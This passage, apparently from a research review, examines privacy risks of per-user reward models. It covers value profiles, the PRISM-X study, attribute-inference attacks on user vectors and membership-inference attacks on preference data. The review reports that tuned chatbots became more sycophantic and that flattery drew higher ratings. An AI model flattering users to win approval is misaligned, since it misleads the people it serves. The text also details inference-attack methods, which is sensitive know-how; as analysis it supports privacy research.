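For instance, suppose the penalty is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their past ratings and 0.93 with the profile. The ratings reduce the penalty by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings. On four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70 per cent. But past ratings may reveal only a small part of someone's values, so a profile could keep 70 per cent of that information and still capture much less than 70 per cent of the person's values.

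Value profiles were also more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets with demographic data. The exception was a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation alone predicted people's answers well.

Only one of the datasets, PRISM, contained choices between chatbot answers, and the results on it were too noisy to support firm conclusions. The others covered survey questions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In the moral-judgement data, the "raters" appear to be statements of values rather than people, so that result is little help in judging how well the method works on individuals.

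Much of the information in a profile may also be about which group someone belongs to. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same profile, they predicted opinion-survey answers and toxicity ratings about as well as with individual profiles. The shared profiles worked less well on the hate-speech data. Someone's cluster could still be sensitive information if, for example, the clusters follow political lines.

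*SOLAR* (2025) addresses individual morality more directly. It describes a system that retrieves information about a particular Reddit user's outlook and gives it to GPT-4o, which predicts whether that user will judge a situation acceptable.

Two of the Reddit users in *SOLAR* called situations unacceptable less than 8 per cent of the time. A program that always guessed "acceptable" would be right about these two more than 92 per cent of the time without using any information about their morals. *SOLAR* therefore uses macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common verdicts equal weight, and reports these users' scores separately. A per-user reward function needs a similar check, because it could predict a person's choices well just by learning what they usually pick. Unlike these Reddit users, someone who clicks on a chatbot's answer also doesn't state a moral verdict.

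Reward scores can reflect opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven publicly available reward models questions from American opinion surveys and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages. The percentages were consistently closer to the views of some groups than others, and these groups were largely the same for all seven models. But the models were not personalized to individual users, and their opinions may have come from the underlying language models rather than from anyone's choices.

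### The PRISM-X experiment

The largest test of individual tuning on real people found that it added little. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back about two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked with four versions of Llama, an open language model from Meta, without knowing which was which:

- the ordinary version;
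- a version tuned on the pooled ratings of PRISM participants;
- a version tuned with P-DPO, which gives each person a learned embedding;
- a version with a written description of the person in its prompt, based on demographics and, for some participants, a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings.

Participants preferred both tuned versions to the ordinary one. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the individually tuned version 5.8 points above it, so individual tuning added about 1.5 points. When they ranked the four versions instead, the difference between the two tuned versions was not statistically significant. They were willing to pay 33 cents a week more for the pooled version than for the ordinary one, and 43 cents more for the individually tuned version.

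The version with a written description came last, 3.6 points below the ordinary one, partly because its answers were shorter. The researchers used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, so commercial assistants probably make better use of written profiles.

Each participant held one conversation about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. If the embeddings had mainly captured values, individual tuning should have helped most in the conversations about values and controversy. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on the type of conversation, but it was so small that differences between types would have been hard to detect.

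The gain could be small even if people's values differ. The pooled model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, and so adapt to someone without any record of who they are. Participants may also have returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, which would have helped the pooled model. The individually tuned version kept an advantage over the ordinary one after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that the embeddings hold preferences that people can't easily put into words, but this experiment can't show whether those preferences are values.

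Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree too readily. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored the tuned versions 0.5 points higher than the untuned ones for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend rather than a tool. This comparison combined the two tuned versions, so it does not show that individual tuning was responsible. Sycophancy and friendliness were both associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. Sycophancy also built up within conversations, as more from either the user or the model tended to produce more from the other in the next turn.

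People might not endorse a disposition that their ratings reveal, such as a liking for flattery. PRISM participants often mentioned honesty when describing their values, yet the returning participants tended to rate flattering answers higher. A reward function fitted to those ratings would record the liking for flattery, and it would be wrong to read it as a statement of the person's values.

At the end, participants rated the acceptability of six ways of personalising an AI system on a 100-point scale. Methods that openly ask people for their preferences or judgements averaged 74, and methods that infer them from other information averaged 53. People were most comfortable with stating their preferences and rating answers, and least comfortable with the use of their physiological responses or psychological characteristics. But a company could try to infer psychological characteristics from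 the ratings, a use of the data that people find much less acceptable.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o read a real participant's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Even the real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69 per cent of the time.

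When GPT-4o chose what to talk about, it favoured subjects like remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or immigration to Britain. Experiments that let simulated users pick the topics are therefore likely to miss many of the conversations where people's values matter most.

### How much six conversations reveal

Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between people in the original PRISM data in how much they rewarded 5 of the 12 text features, above all length. But when they estimated each person's weights twice, once from each half of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. The typical participant had held just six conversations, and simulations confirmed that this was too few to recover individual weights, even though the differences were real.

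A pooled model with no personal information predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher with 65.8 per cent accuracy. Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model, also without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. As in Ma and colleagues' tests, a good general model predicted many preferences without information about the person.

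These results apply to short histories. A company with years of someone's choices might be able to estimate that person's weights far more precisely, but neither PRISM study tested this.

### Can anyone read the values in a reward function?

Shenfeld and colleagues obtained labels for PReF's base reward functions, and these labels described only style, as did the traits of the simulated users whose preferences the functions were learned from. They also trained PReF on controversial prompts from PRISM, with simulated users whose profiles included the real participants' descriptions of their values. But they did not label the base reward functions from that experiment, so it is unclear whether any of those functions tracked values.

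Labels can also mislead. GPT-4 wrote PReF's labels. If answers that defended tradition were also more formal, GPT-4 might label a function "formal" when it was really about tradition.

Value profiles are easier to read because they are in plain English. But Sorensen and colleagues set out to describe people in terms of values, and a language model given that task might write "values efficiency" about someone who merely likes short answers. The researchers found that changing a profile changed the predicted ratings in sensible ways, which shows that the profile's wording affects the predictions, but the profile could still be wrong about the person.

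A better test for a per-user reward function would use pairs of answers that take opposite sides but match in length, tone and quality of argument. If a person's fitted weights predicted their choices across many such pairs, on subjects the training data had not covered, the result would be hard to attribute to taste. Neither PReF's developers nor the PRISM-X researchers ran such a test.

### Why a wrong record can still do harm

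Companies and governments act on the information they have, even when it is wrong. If a model records a supporter of abortion rights as an opponent, an assistant might give that person a slanted answer to a medical question, and an employer who obtained the record might judge them by it. The person would struggle to correct the mistake, because they never stated the opinion and the model stores it as numbers they can't interpret.

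The error can also reinforce itself. If the assistant mostly offers answers that fit the recorded opinion, the person has few chances to choose anything else, so their later choices will seem to confirm that opinion.

Mistakes are especially common when someone searches for a rare trait. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users hold a view that a government wants to punish, and that a classifier correctly classifies 90 per cent of the people who hold it and 90 per cent of those who don't. The classifier would flag 900 people who hold the view and 9,900 who don't, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not hold it.

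## Inferring sensitive attributes from preferences and embeddings

Attribute inference means predicting a characteristic that a person has not disclosed, such as their religion, from other data about them or from a model. Someone with a collection of user vectors could try this if some of the users had disclosed the characteristic.

### What a guess would get right anyway

Many such guesses would be right without the vector. If 72 per cent of a film site's users are men, a program that always guesses "man" is right 72 per cent of the time. A vector discloses something only if guesses made with it are more accurate than guesses made from base rates and already known facts alone.

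*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) made this comparison for models in general. Imputation means filling in missing entries in a table from the entries that are present. In one experiment on Texas hospital records, an attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation alone was correct for 62 per cent of the picks, and an attacker who could also inspect the internals of a model trained on patient records was correct for 64 per cent. With only 50 similar records, the figures were 24 and 50 per cent, so the model helped more when the attacker had little data. Jayaraman and Evans also re-ran earlier attacks that could only query a model. These revealed nothing beyond what imputation did, and several did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

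Personal data sometimes adds a lot to what demographic details reveal. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook likes and status updates. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to a model that already had people's socio-demographic details explained a further 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in income, which is the better measure of what the Facebook data disclosed.

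The comparison for a user vector also depends on who holds the vector. A program computes it from a person's choices and the shared model, so it can't contain more information about the person than those two sources do. A company that still has all the choices gains convenience from the vector but no new information. The vector matters more to someone who obtains it without the choices, or to the company after it has deleted the old chats.

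### The standard test

Researchers usually test for leakage by training a classifier on vectors from people whose attribute they know and checking its guesses about people it has not seen. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, argue that the interesting case is an attacker with very few labelled examples, about 10 to 50 for each possible value of the attribute.

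Embeddings can hold personal information that their developers did not intend to record. In one study, one type of network learned sentence embeddings by matching sentences that occur together, such as a remark and its reply. This task does not require the network to identify anyone. But with 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a classifier could use the embeddings to tell hundreds of authors apart, 1.5 to 3 times as well as with earlier methods.

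### Film ratings and Facebook likes

Research on inferring attributes from preferences began well before chatbots. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender system, a program that suggests films or products, could infer users' gender from their film ratings if a fairly small number of other users had disclosed theirs. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) report that one such classifier was 80.2 per cent accurate. In MovieLens, a collection of film ratings that researchers often use for these tests, 71.7 per cent of users are men, so the classifier is less than nine percentage points more accurate than guessing that every user is a man.

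The best-known study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), made its predictions from people's Facebook likes alone. Its model distinguished gay from straight men in 88 per cent of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent, and African Americans from white Americans in 95 per cent. It predicted openness, a personality trait, nearly as accurately as a person's score on a personality test predicts their score when they retake it.

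The method resembles reward factorization. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski and colleagues used singular value decomposition to compress a table of 55,000 likes into 100 numbers per person, then predicted the attributes from those numbers. The 100 numbers were in effect a user vector, though they were built from public endorsements of named things rather than choices between two answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also use singular value decomposition to get their first guess at people's weights.

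The percentages for these pairs of groups are AUCs, so they don't mean that 88 per cent of the men the model would label gay are gay. That share depends on how common the trait is, as with the government's search for a rare view.

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have some private trait. A classifier flags 80 per cent of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 80 per cent of the people without it (its specificity). It therefore flags 80 of the 100 people who have the trait and 180 of the 900 who don't. Only 80 of the 260 flagged people, about 31 per cent, have the trait.

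If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.88. So a model as accurate as the one for sexual orientation would be wrong about most of the people it flagged if the trait were this rare.

A flag would nonetheless raise the chance that someone has the trait from 10 to 31 per cent, which could be enough for an employer or a police force to act on. Overall accuracy does not reflect this risk, since the classifier labels 80 per cent of people correctly, while a program that flags nobody labels 90 per cent correctly and reveals nothing.

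### Leakage from user vectors

*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) notes that people often think of embeddings as private because nobody can read them directly. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) tested this on the user vectors inside a film recommender in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. Their experiment is the closest analogue to a test on per-user reward functions. The recommender used Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which learns from pairs of items, one that the person chose and one that they didn't. It combines a user's vector with a film's vector the same way PReF combines weights and scores.

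The researchers trained the recommender on about a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people, without using their gender or age. They then tested whether a classifier could predict both from the recommender's vectors.

| Numbers in each user vector | Gender predicted correctly | Age group predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the largest group) | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 41.3% |
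| 20 | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% | up to 44.9% |

The vectors leaked a modest amount of information about sensitive attributes. Most of the improvement for gender came from the first ten numbers, so even a short vector can disclose something, and having only six or eight weights does not make PReF's vectors safe. A classifier given the full ratings achieved 80 per cent, which suggests that the vectors revealed most of what the ratings did.

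Other tests on recommenders found leakage of a similar size. In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), attackers inferred attributes such as gender and age from user embeddings with an average balanced accuracy of 0.59. Balanced accuracy gives each group equal weight, so random guessing between two groups scores 0.5. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports 76.4 per cent accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens from the recommended films alone, about the same as Resheff and colleagues got from the vectors.

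Resheff and colleagues also prove that some leakage is unavoidable when predictions are good enough:

if I(v; v̂) > H(v | d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

Here v is what the person chooses, v̂ is the system's prediction and d is a private attribute. I(v; v̂) is the amount of information the prediction gives about the choice, and H(v | d) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If I(v; v̂) is greater than H(v | d), the prediction must contain information about the attribute, and the user vector must contain at least as much.

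They conclude that any "meaningful" recommender will leak sensitive attributes, but the theorem's condition is hard to meet. A choice between two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a reward model that is right 75 per cent of the time removes about 0.19 bits of it. The theorem then applies only to an attribute that leaves less than 0.19 bits of uncertainty, so the attribute alone would have to predict the choice about 97 per cent of the time. Hardly any attribute predicts a person's choices that well across their ordinary questions to a chatbot. For reward models at their present accuracy, only experiments can show whether vectors leak these attributes.

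### Questions chosen to expose an attribute

A recommender can also select its questions to reveal something a user has kept private. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one that appears to be learning a new user's taste while it infers their gender, age or politics.

The system starts with ratings from people who have disclosed an attribute such as the party they support. It uses these ratings to estimate how differently Democrats and Republicans rate each television programme, after accounting for individual taste. For a new user, it calculates how certain its estimate of their party is likely to be after they rate each programme. It requests a rating for the programme that would make the estimate most certain, updates the estimate and repeats the process until the estimate is certain enough.

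One of the three datasets contained 992 Americans' ratings of 50 television programmes. Using each person's full ratings, four kinds of classifier predicted political party with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.78. On the film datasets, about 20 well-chosen questions gave results reasonably close to those of standard methods that used all of a person's ratings. The system still predicted users' other ratings about as well as if it had asked its questions in random order, so a user would have had trouble noticing that the questions were chosen to infer a sensitive attribute.

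A much cruder version nearly matched this for politics. It used a fixed sequence of questions about the programmes with the biggest partisan gap, whatever the user answered. However, the researchers replayed existing ratings instead of interviewing real users, so they could ask only about programmes each person had already rated.

PReF chooses questions in much the same way, but to reduce uncertainty about a person's weights instead of their party. A company could use it to infer a sensitive attribute by changing the quantity it minimizes, if some users had disclosed that attribute. It would also be less limited by existing items than a recommender is. Bhagat and colleagues had to choose from 50 existing programmes, but PReF has a language model write the two answers, and the model could write a pair designed to divide people by party.

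A system built only to personalise answers might ask the same questions as one built to infer private attributes. Suppose it already has a good estimate of how much a user likes long answers but has no idea whether the user likes answers that defend tradition. A question about tradition would then be the most informative one for personalisation, and it would also help expose the user's politics. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the questions alone whether a company was looking for a private attribute.

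Advertisers could also infer a private attribute from which ads each person interacts with. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) sets out a framework for doing this through a series of campaigns with different targeting rules. Platform limits, such as minimum audience sizes and rules on sensitive categories, make this harder.

### Annotators' labels and survey answers

Annotators label text for researchers, for instance as toxic or harmless. Because annotators often disagree, some models learn an embedding for each one, which serves a purpose similar to that of a user vector.

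In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found demographic patterns in one dataset, where people had judged how positive or negative sentences were. They sorted the annotators into five clusters, and the most common demographic features differed between clusters. But they chose the number of clusters by eye and did not test whether a classifier could predict an annotator's demographics.

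The model gave each annotator a unique "annotator embedding" and an "annotation embedding", the average of the embeddings of the labels the person had used. The clusters appeared in the annotation embeddings, which depend only on how often someone used each label, not on which sentences they applied it to. Two people who disagree about every sentence could have the same annotation embedding. The clusters may therefore reflect habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale, which can differ between groups without revealing anyone's opinions.

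*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that annotator embeddings of eight numbers had "little to no predictive power" for demographics. When the researchers tried to cluster the embeddings, demographic groups were not linearly separable. The embeddings may have contained too little information about each annotator to reveal demographics, since each had rated only 20 sentences and the embeddings also did little to improve predictions of people's ratings.

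The same study did infer attributes from a short survey. The questions seem harmless: which forums and social media a person uses, whether they have seen toxic comments, whether they consider them a problem, and how they feel about technology's effect on people's lives. The table compares predictions based on the answers with always guessing the most common group.

| Attribute | From survey answers | Most common group |
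|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 9% |
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

Jaggi and colleagues conclude that "seemingly innocuous" survey data can reveal demographics, especially race and gender. Their result for gender supports this, but their result for race is doubtful because it relies on the largest racial group making up just 9 per cent of people. That would require at least eleven groups of nearly equal size, which is implausible for annotators in the United States and Canada. If the largest group's true share was above 47 per cent, predicting race from the survey answers was less accurate than always guessing that group. Predicting LGBT status from the answers was much less accurate than always guessing the most common category.

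### Weaker results for politics and morals

Politics and moral values are often much harder to predict than gender. For *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) recorded a month of web browsing or phone use from 7,633 Americans who had also filled in psychological questionnaires. Their classifiers predicted gender with an AUC of 0.90 and ethnicity with 0.74, but political affiliation with only 0.60. When the researchers left out independents and libertarians, the AUC for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans was 0.70.

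The moral categories came from a theory that divides moral concerns into five "foundations". AUCs ranged from 0.58 for fairness to 0.67 for purity, which covers concerns such as chastity and self-control. The average AUC for ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, was about 0.60.

An AUC of 0.60 is a small improvement on guessing. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 57 per cent. For a trait that half of people have, the classifier is right 57 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. For the trait that 10 per cent have, 13 per cent of those flagged would have it, only slightly more than in the whole population.

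Results for the same attribute also vary a lot between studies. Kalimeri and colleagues compare Kosinski's AUC of 0.85 for predicting political party with the 0.63 that Youyou and colleagues got in a later study of Facebook users. A single study's result is therefore a poor guide to how well an attribute can be predicted from another dataset.

Kalimeri's classifiers did use sensible predictors. Visits to Fox News or the *Huffington Post* helped separate people with different moral outlooks, and frequent use of a Bible app helped predict concern with purity. But the researchers knew only which websites people visited, not which pages they read, and they suggest that people's writing reveals their morals more clearly than their browsing does. A choice between two arguments about abortion is much closer to a moral statement than a visit to a news site is, so per-user reward functions might reveal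 more about morals than browsing data does if users make enough such choices.

### What language models infer from text

Language models let an attacker infer attributes from a person's writing without training a classifier. The attacker gives the model the text and asks for the writer's age, location or other details, and the model returns a guess for each. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attack this way and proposes a defence.

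According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments from 520 Reddit profiles, and its top guesses were right 84.6 per cent of the time for attributes such as age, occupation, location and income. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the test may favour details that a careful reader could find. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, visited 1,384 X accounts themselves and inferred the owners' age, gender, social class and politics. GPT-4o was significantly better than o3 at inferring class and politics.

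A single conversation with a chatbot seems to reveal less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes of PRISM participants from one conversation each. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common answer for only two attributes, gender (58.6 per cent against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For religion it scored 58.8 per cent, slightly below the baseline of 59.9.

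The test probably understates the risk for contested subjects. Kimi declined to respond for 530 of the 8,011 conversations, generally those about controversial topics, where people may reveal the most. The researchers had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing power, and a company would usually have many conversations with the same person.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of two smaller language models, which did only slightly better than guessing. The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted how the models advised someone, and it was partly a proxy for the person's group. This supports the earlier suggestion to separate what a person's questions reveal from what their choices reveal.

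*PrimeX* (2025) went beyond demographics to people's basic beliefs about the world, such as whether it is good or safe. A version of GPT-4o trained on people's demographics, opinions and explanations of those opinions became significantly better at predicting these two beliefs. Results for other beliefs were mixed, so even people's own explanations gave only a partial view of their outlook.

### The missing test on reward functions

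No one appears to have published an attribute-inference test on per-user reward functions for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report AUCs for PReF, which improved on a single shared model by 10 to 15 per cent after fewer than ten answers from a user. These AUCs measure how well PReF predicts simulated users' choices, not whether a real person's religion or politics can be inferred from its weights.

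The analogy with recommenders holds mathematically because the two kinds of vector work in the same way. A classifier that can detect gender in one kind could detect it in the other if it were there.

The data differ much more. MovieLens users rated an average of about 166 films each, while tests of per-user reward functions typically use 10 to 40 comparisons. People also choose which films to watch, and those choices may reveal more than their ratings do, whereas in a pairwise comparison the system picks both options. If the base reward functions measure only style, a user's weights reveal little about their politics.

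Reward functions could be more revealing than film recommenders in some ways. The answers users compare can state opinions, on immigration for example, which films rarely do. A company could also collect far more comparisons from a regular user than any experiment has. The recommender studies make leakage plausible, but their figures therefore can't serve as estimates for reward functions.

Researchers already have suitable data for a direct test. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the Community Alignment Dataset, in which 1,220 people in India and the United States held 26,521 conversations in English and repeatedly chose the best of four answers. The dataset records their age, education, ethnicity, gender and political stance. About three-quarters of the conversations began with a preset prompt, such as a request for popular cafés. The preset prompts make it easier to study choices separately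 from topics, but they also mean that many of the choices have little to do with politics.

PRISM records participants' religion and lets them choose their own topics, but it has less data on each person. *Drift* (2025) reports a maximum of 50 items per participant and describes this as too few to build a reliable reference reward model for any of them.

A convincing test would fit a vector to each person and train a classifier on some of the vectors to predict a sensitive attribute, such as political stance. It would then compare the classifier's AUC on the remaining people with the AUC of classifiers given only their other demographics or only their prompts. The researchers would also have to check that the vectors improved predictions of people's choices. If the preference model ignored the vectors, failing to find political stance in them would prove little.

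## Detecting and re-identifying the people whose choices trained a model

To use a preference model against someone, an attacker has to connect that person with the model or its training data. The attacker could check whether a particular comparison was in the data, check whether a particular person contributed any data, or identify the person behind an unnamed user vector. Nearly all published attacks are designed to detect single records in a shared model's training data, and there seem to be none on per-user reward functions.

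The fact that someone's data trained a model can itself be sensitive. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained only on data from people with a rare disease. Anyone who can show that a person's data was used to train it learns that the person has the disease. A preference dataset from users of an addiction helpline would raise the same problem, even if every comparison in it were about an unrelated topic, such as recipes.

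### Confidence on seen and unseen records

Membership inference means testing whether a given record or person was in a model's training data. It works because a model often fits the records it was trained on better than similar records it wasn't. Suppose a reward model gives the answer a person picked a probability of 0.95 on comparisons from its training data, but only 0.70 on new ones. A high probability for the picked answer is then a clue that the comparison was in the training data.

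A high score for the chosen answer is weak evidence by itself that a record was in the training data, because some comparisons are easy. Almost any reward model will score a clear answer above gibberish, whether or not it was trained on that pair. Attackers therefore compare the model's score with that of a reference model, which was not trained on the record. If the model gives the chosen answer 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.60, the record was probably in the training data, but if the reference model gives it 0.94, the attacker has learned nothing.

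The size of the gap depends on how much the model overfits, meaning how much more closely it fits its training records than new ones. If it predicts new comparisons exactly as well as those it was trained on, an attacker has no gap to measure.

### Attacks on preference data

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) designed an attack specifically for comparisons. They trained some language models with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

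To test whether a comparison was in the training data, researchers divided the probability that the trained model would write each answer by the probability that a reference model would. They subtracted the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. If training made the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the result is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A large result suggests that the comparison was in the training data.

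They tested this on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer was the one with more votes, and on film reviews from IMDB, where the preferred review was the more positive one. The table shows the AUCs for detecting whole comparisons. GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019, and Mistral-7B is larger and more recent.

| Model and training method | Stack Exchange | IMDB |
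|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, PPO | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 0.52 | 0.51 |

After DPO on Stack Exchange, the attack rarely ranked an unseen comparison above a seen one. It was much weaker on the film reviews, probably because the task was too easy to require memorising. After training on a fifth of the data, Mistral-7B could distinguish preferred from rejected reviews more than 90 per cent of the time.

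The PPO results are close to guessing, but they provide little evidence about reward models. Feng and colleagues attacked the finished language model, while under PPO the reward model learns directly from the comparisons. A company that personalises answers with reward functions would have to protect those functions too.

The attacker must also be able to read the probabilities that the trained model assigns to text, and must have a suitable reference model, such as the public model that the developer started from. Feng and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic and treat their results as a practical upper bound. However, their attack on a 7-billion-parameter model still reached an AUC of 0.88 on Stack Exchange with an imperfect reference, a related model with 3 billion parameters.

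Sometimes an attacker already knows which two answers a person saw and wants to know which one they picked. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attack for this case. It measures how strongly the trained model favours one answer over the other and compares this with a model that was not trained on the choices, because anyone can guess many choices from the text alone. When the two answers take opposing sides on abortion, the person's choice is far more sensitive than the pair's presence in the data.

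A more powerful attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many extra models. The attacker trains some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the target model resembles. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, adapts LiRA to preference comparisons as LiRA-J. It reports privacy vulnerabilities across a range of datasets and model families, and examines how the training method and measures against overfitting affect the risk. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, so LiRA-J is better suited to a company auditing its own system than to an outsider.

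LiRA may be less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the share of LiRA's positive identifications that are correct drops substantially from nearly 100% when developers limit overfitting and few of the candidate records are in the training data. The records it flags most confidently also change from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of records remains informative.

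### Small add-ons and careful benchmarks

A company could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to give each customer their own version of a language model. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra numbers. Some researchers had concluded that these add-ons are too small to expose their training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 attacks on three language models, each adapted separately to news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. Each test used 512 records from the training data and 512 that were not in it.

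The best attack on Meta's Llama-2 had an AUC of 0.775 for the medical questions and 0.721 for the conversations after three passes through the data, a conservative setting that kept overfitting low. After ten passes, the best AUCs approached 1. The attacker had full access to the add-on and the original model, as anyone does when a developer publishes an add-on online. Without the original model as a reference, the same attack had an AUC of only 0.689 on the medical questions.

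*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results. It ran 18 general-purpose attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose public training data includes preference data. The study closely matched the records from inside and outside the training data on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best attacks averaged an AUC of only 0.68. When the study deliberately let the two sets of records differ, some AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42. A high AUC can therefore come from differences between the two sets rather than from the model's memorization of either.

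All of these studies attacked shared models, and LoRA-Leak did not use preference data. The risk for per-user models probably depends on how many numbers the model stores for each person. In the invented example with weights for bluntness and length, one choice raised the model's confidence equally for that pair of answers and for every other pair with the same difference in bluntness and length. Someone who inspected the weights could learn that the person likes blunt, short answers, but not which answers they had compared.

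A short user vector may thus reveal little about individual comparisons but still reveal the disposition behind them. A P-DPO embedding or a personal LoRA add-on contains far more numbers and might learn from only a few dozen comparisons. Feng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that smaller training sets carry a higher risk, so these larger personal models seem the most urgent to test.

### Finding a person without their records

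An attacker who wants to know whether someone took part may not have any of the records that person contributed. Kandpal and colleagues showed that other writing by the same person can be enough. Their attack calculates

score = average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

where each x is a fresh piece of the person's writing, p(x) is its probability under the trained model and p_ref(x) is its probability under a reference model. If the trained model finds the person's writing unusually predictable, it probably learned from something else they wrote.

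The researchers fine-tuned small language models on three collections of text. The attack had an AUC of 0.88 for the senders of emails at the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news websites (each counted as one "user") and 0.56 for Reddit users. The Enron data had only 136 senders, compared with 5,194 Reddit users, so each sender supplied a large share of the text. Emails also contain names and signatures that make their senders distinctive. When they inserted the same ten-token phrase into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

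Even the Enron attack was a poor basis for concluding that any particular person had taken part. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-participants, it correctly flagged only 4.4 per cent of participants. If one person in a hundred had taken part, more than 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be non-participants.

The same method could in principle work on choices. An attacker would collect some of a person's new choices and check whether a reward model predicted them better than a reference model did. One click carries much less information than an email, so the attacker would probably need many clicks.

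### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at reward models directly, using PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different selections of people, so that every person's comparisons were in the training data for 20 models and missing from it for the other 5. They then calculated counterfactual memorization:

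memorization = average probability of the chosen answer when the comparison was in the training data − average probability when it was not

If the averages were 0.90 and 0.60, the memorization would be 0.30. The researchers always left out all of a person's comparisons together, so the measure also reflects how much a model gains from that person's other choices.

High scores were rare. Memorization was strongest for comparisons in which people greatly preferred one answer, even though it is least needed there. In PRISM, memorization also depended heavily on which of the 21 language models had written the answers.

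In the Community Alignment data, the reward models also memorised a trait of the raters. Comparisons from people with at most a secondary education had high memorisation scores, mainly because the models predicted them badly when those people were missing from the training data. The models were never given anyone's education level. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or choice of topics, but almost all of its members joined in a second wave of recruitment that aimed to include more people with less education. They conclude that the models memorised this trait through people's prompts and preferences.

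That conclusion rests on a statistical association, and the estimates are noisy because only five models were trained without each person's data. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new comparisons. A reward model tuned for use would probably memorise less.

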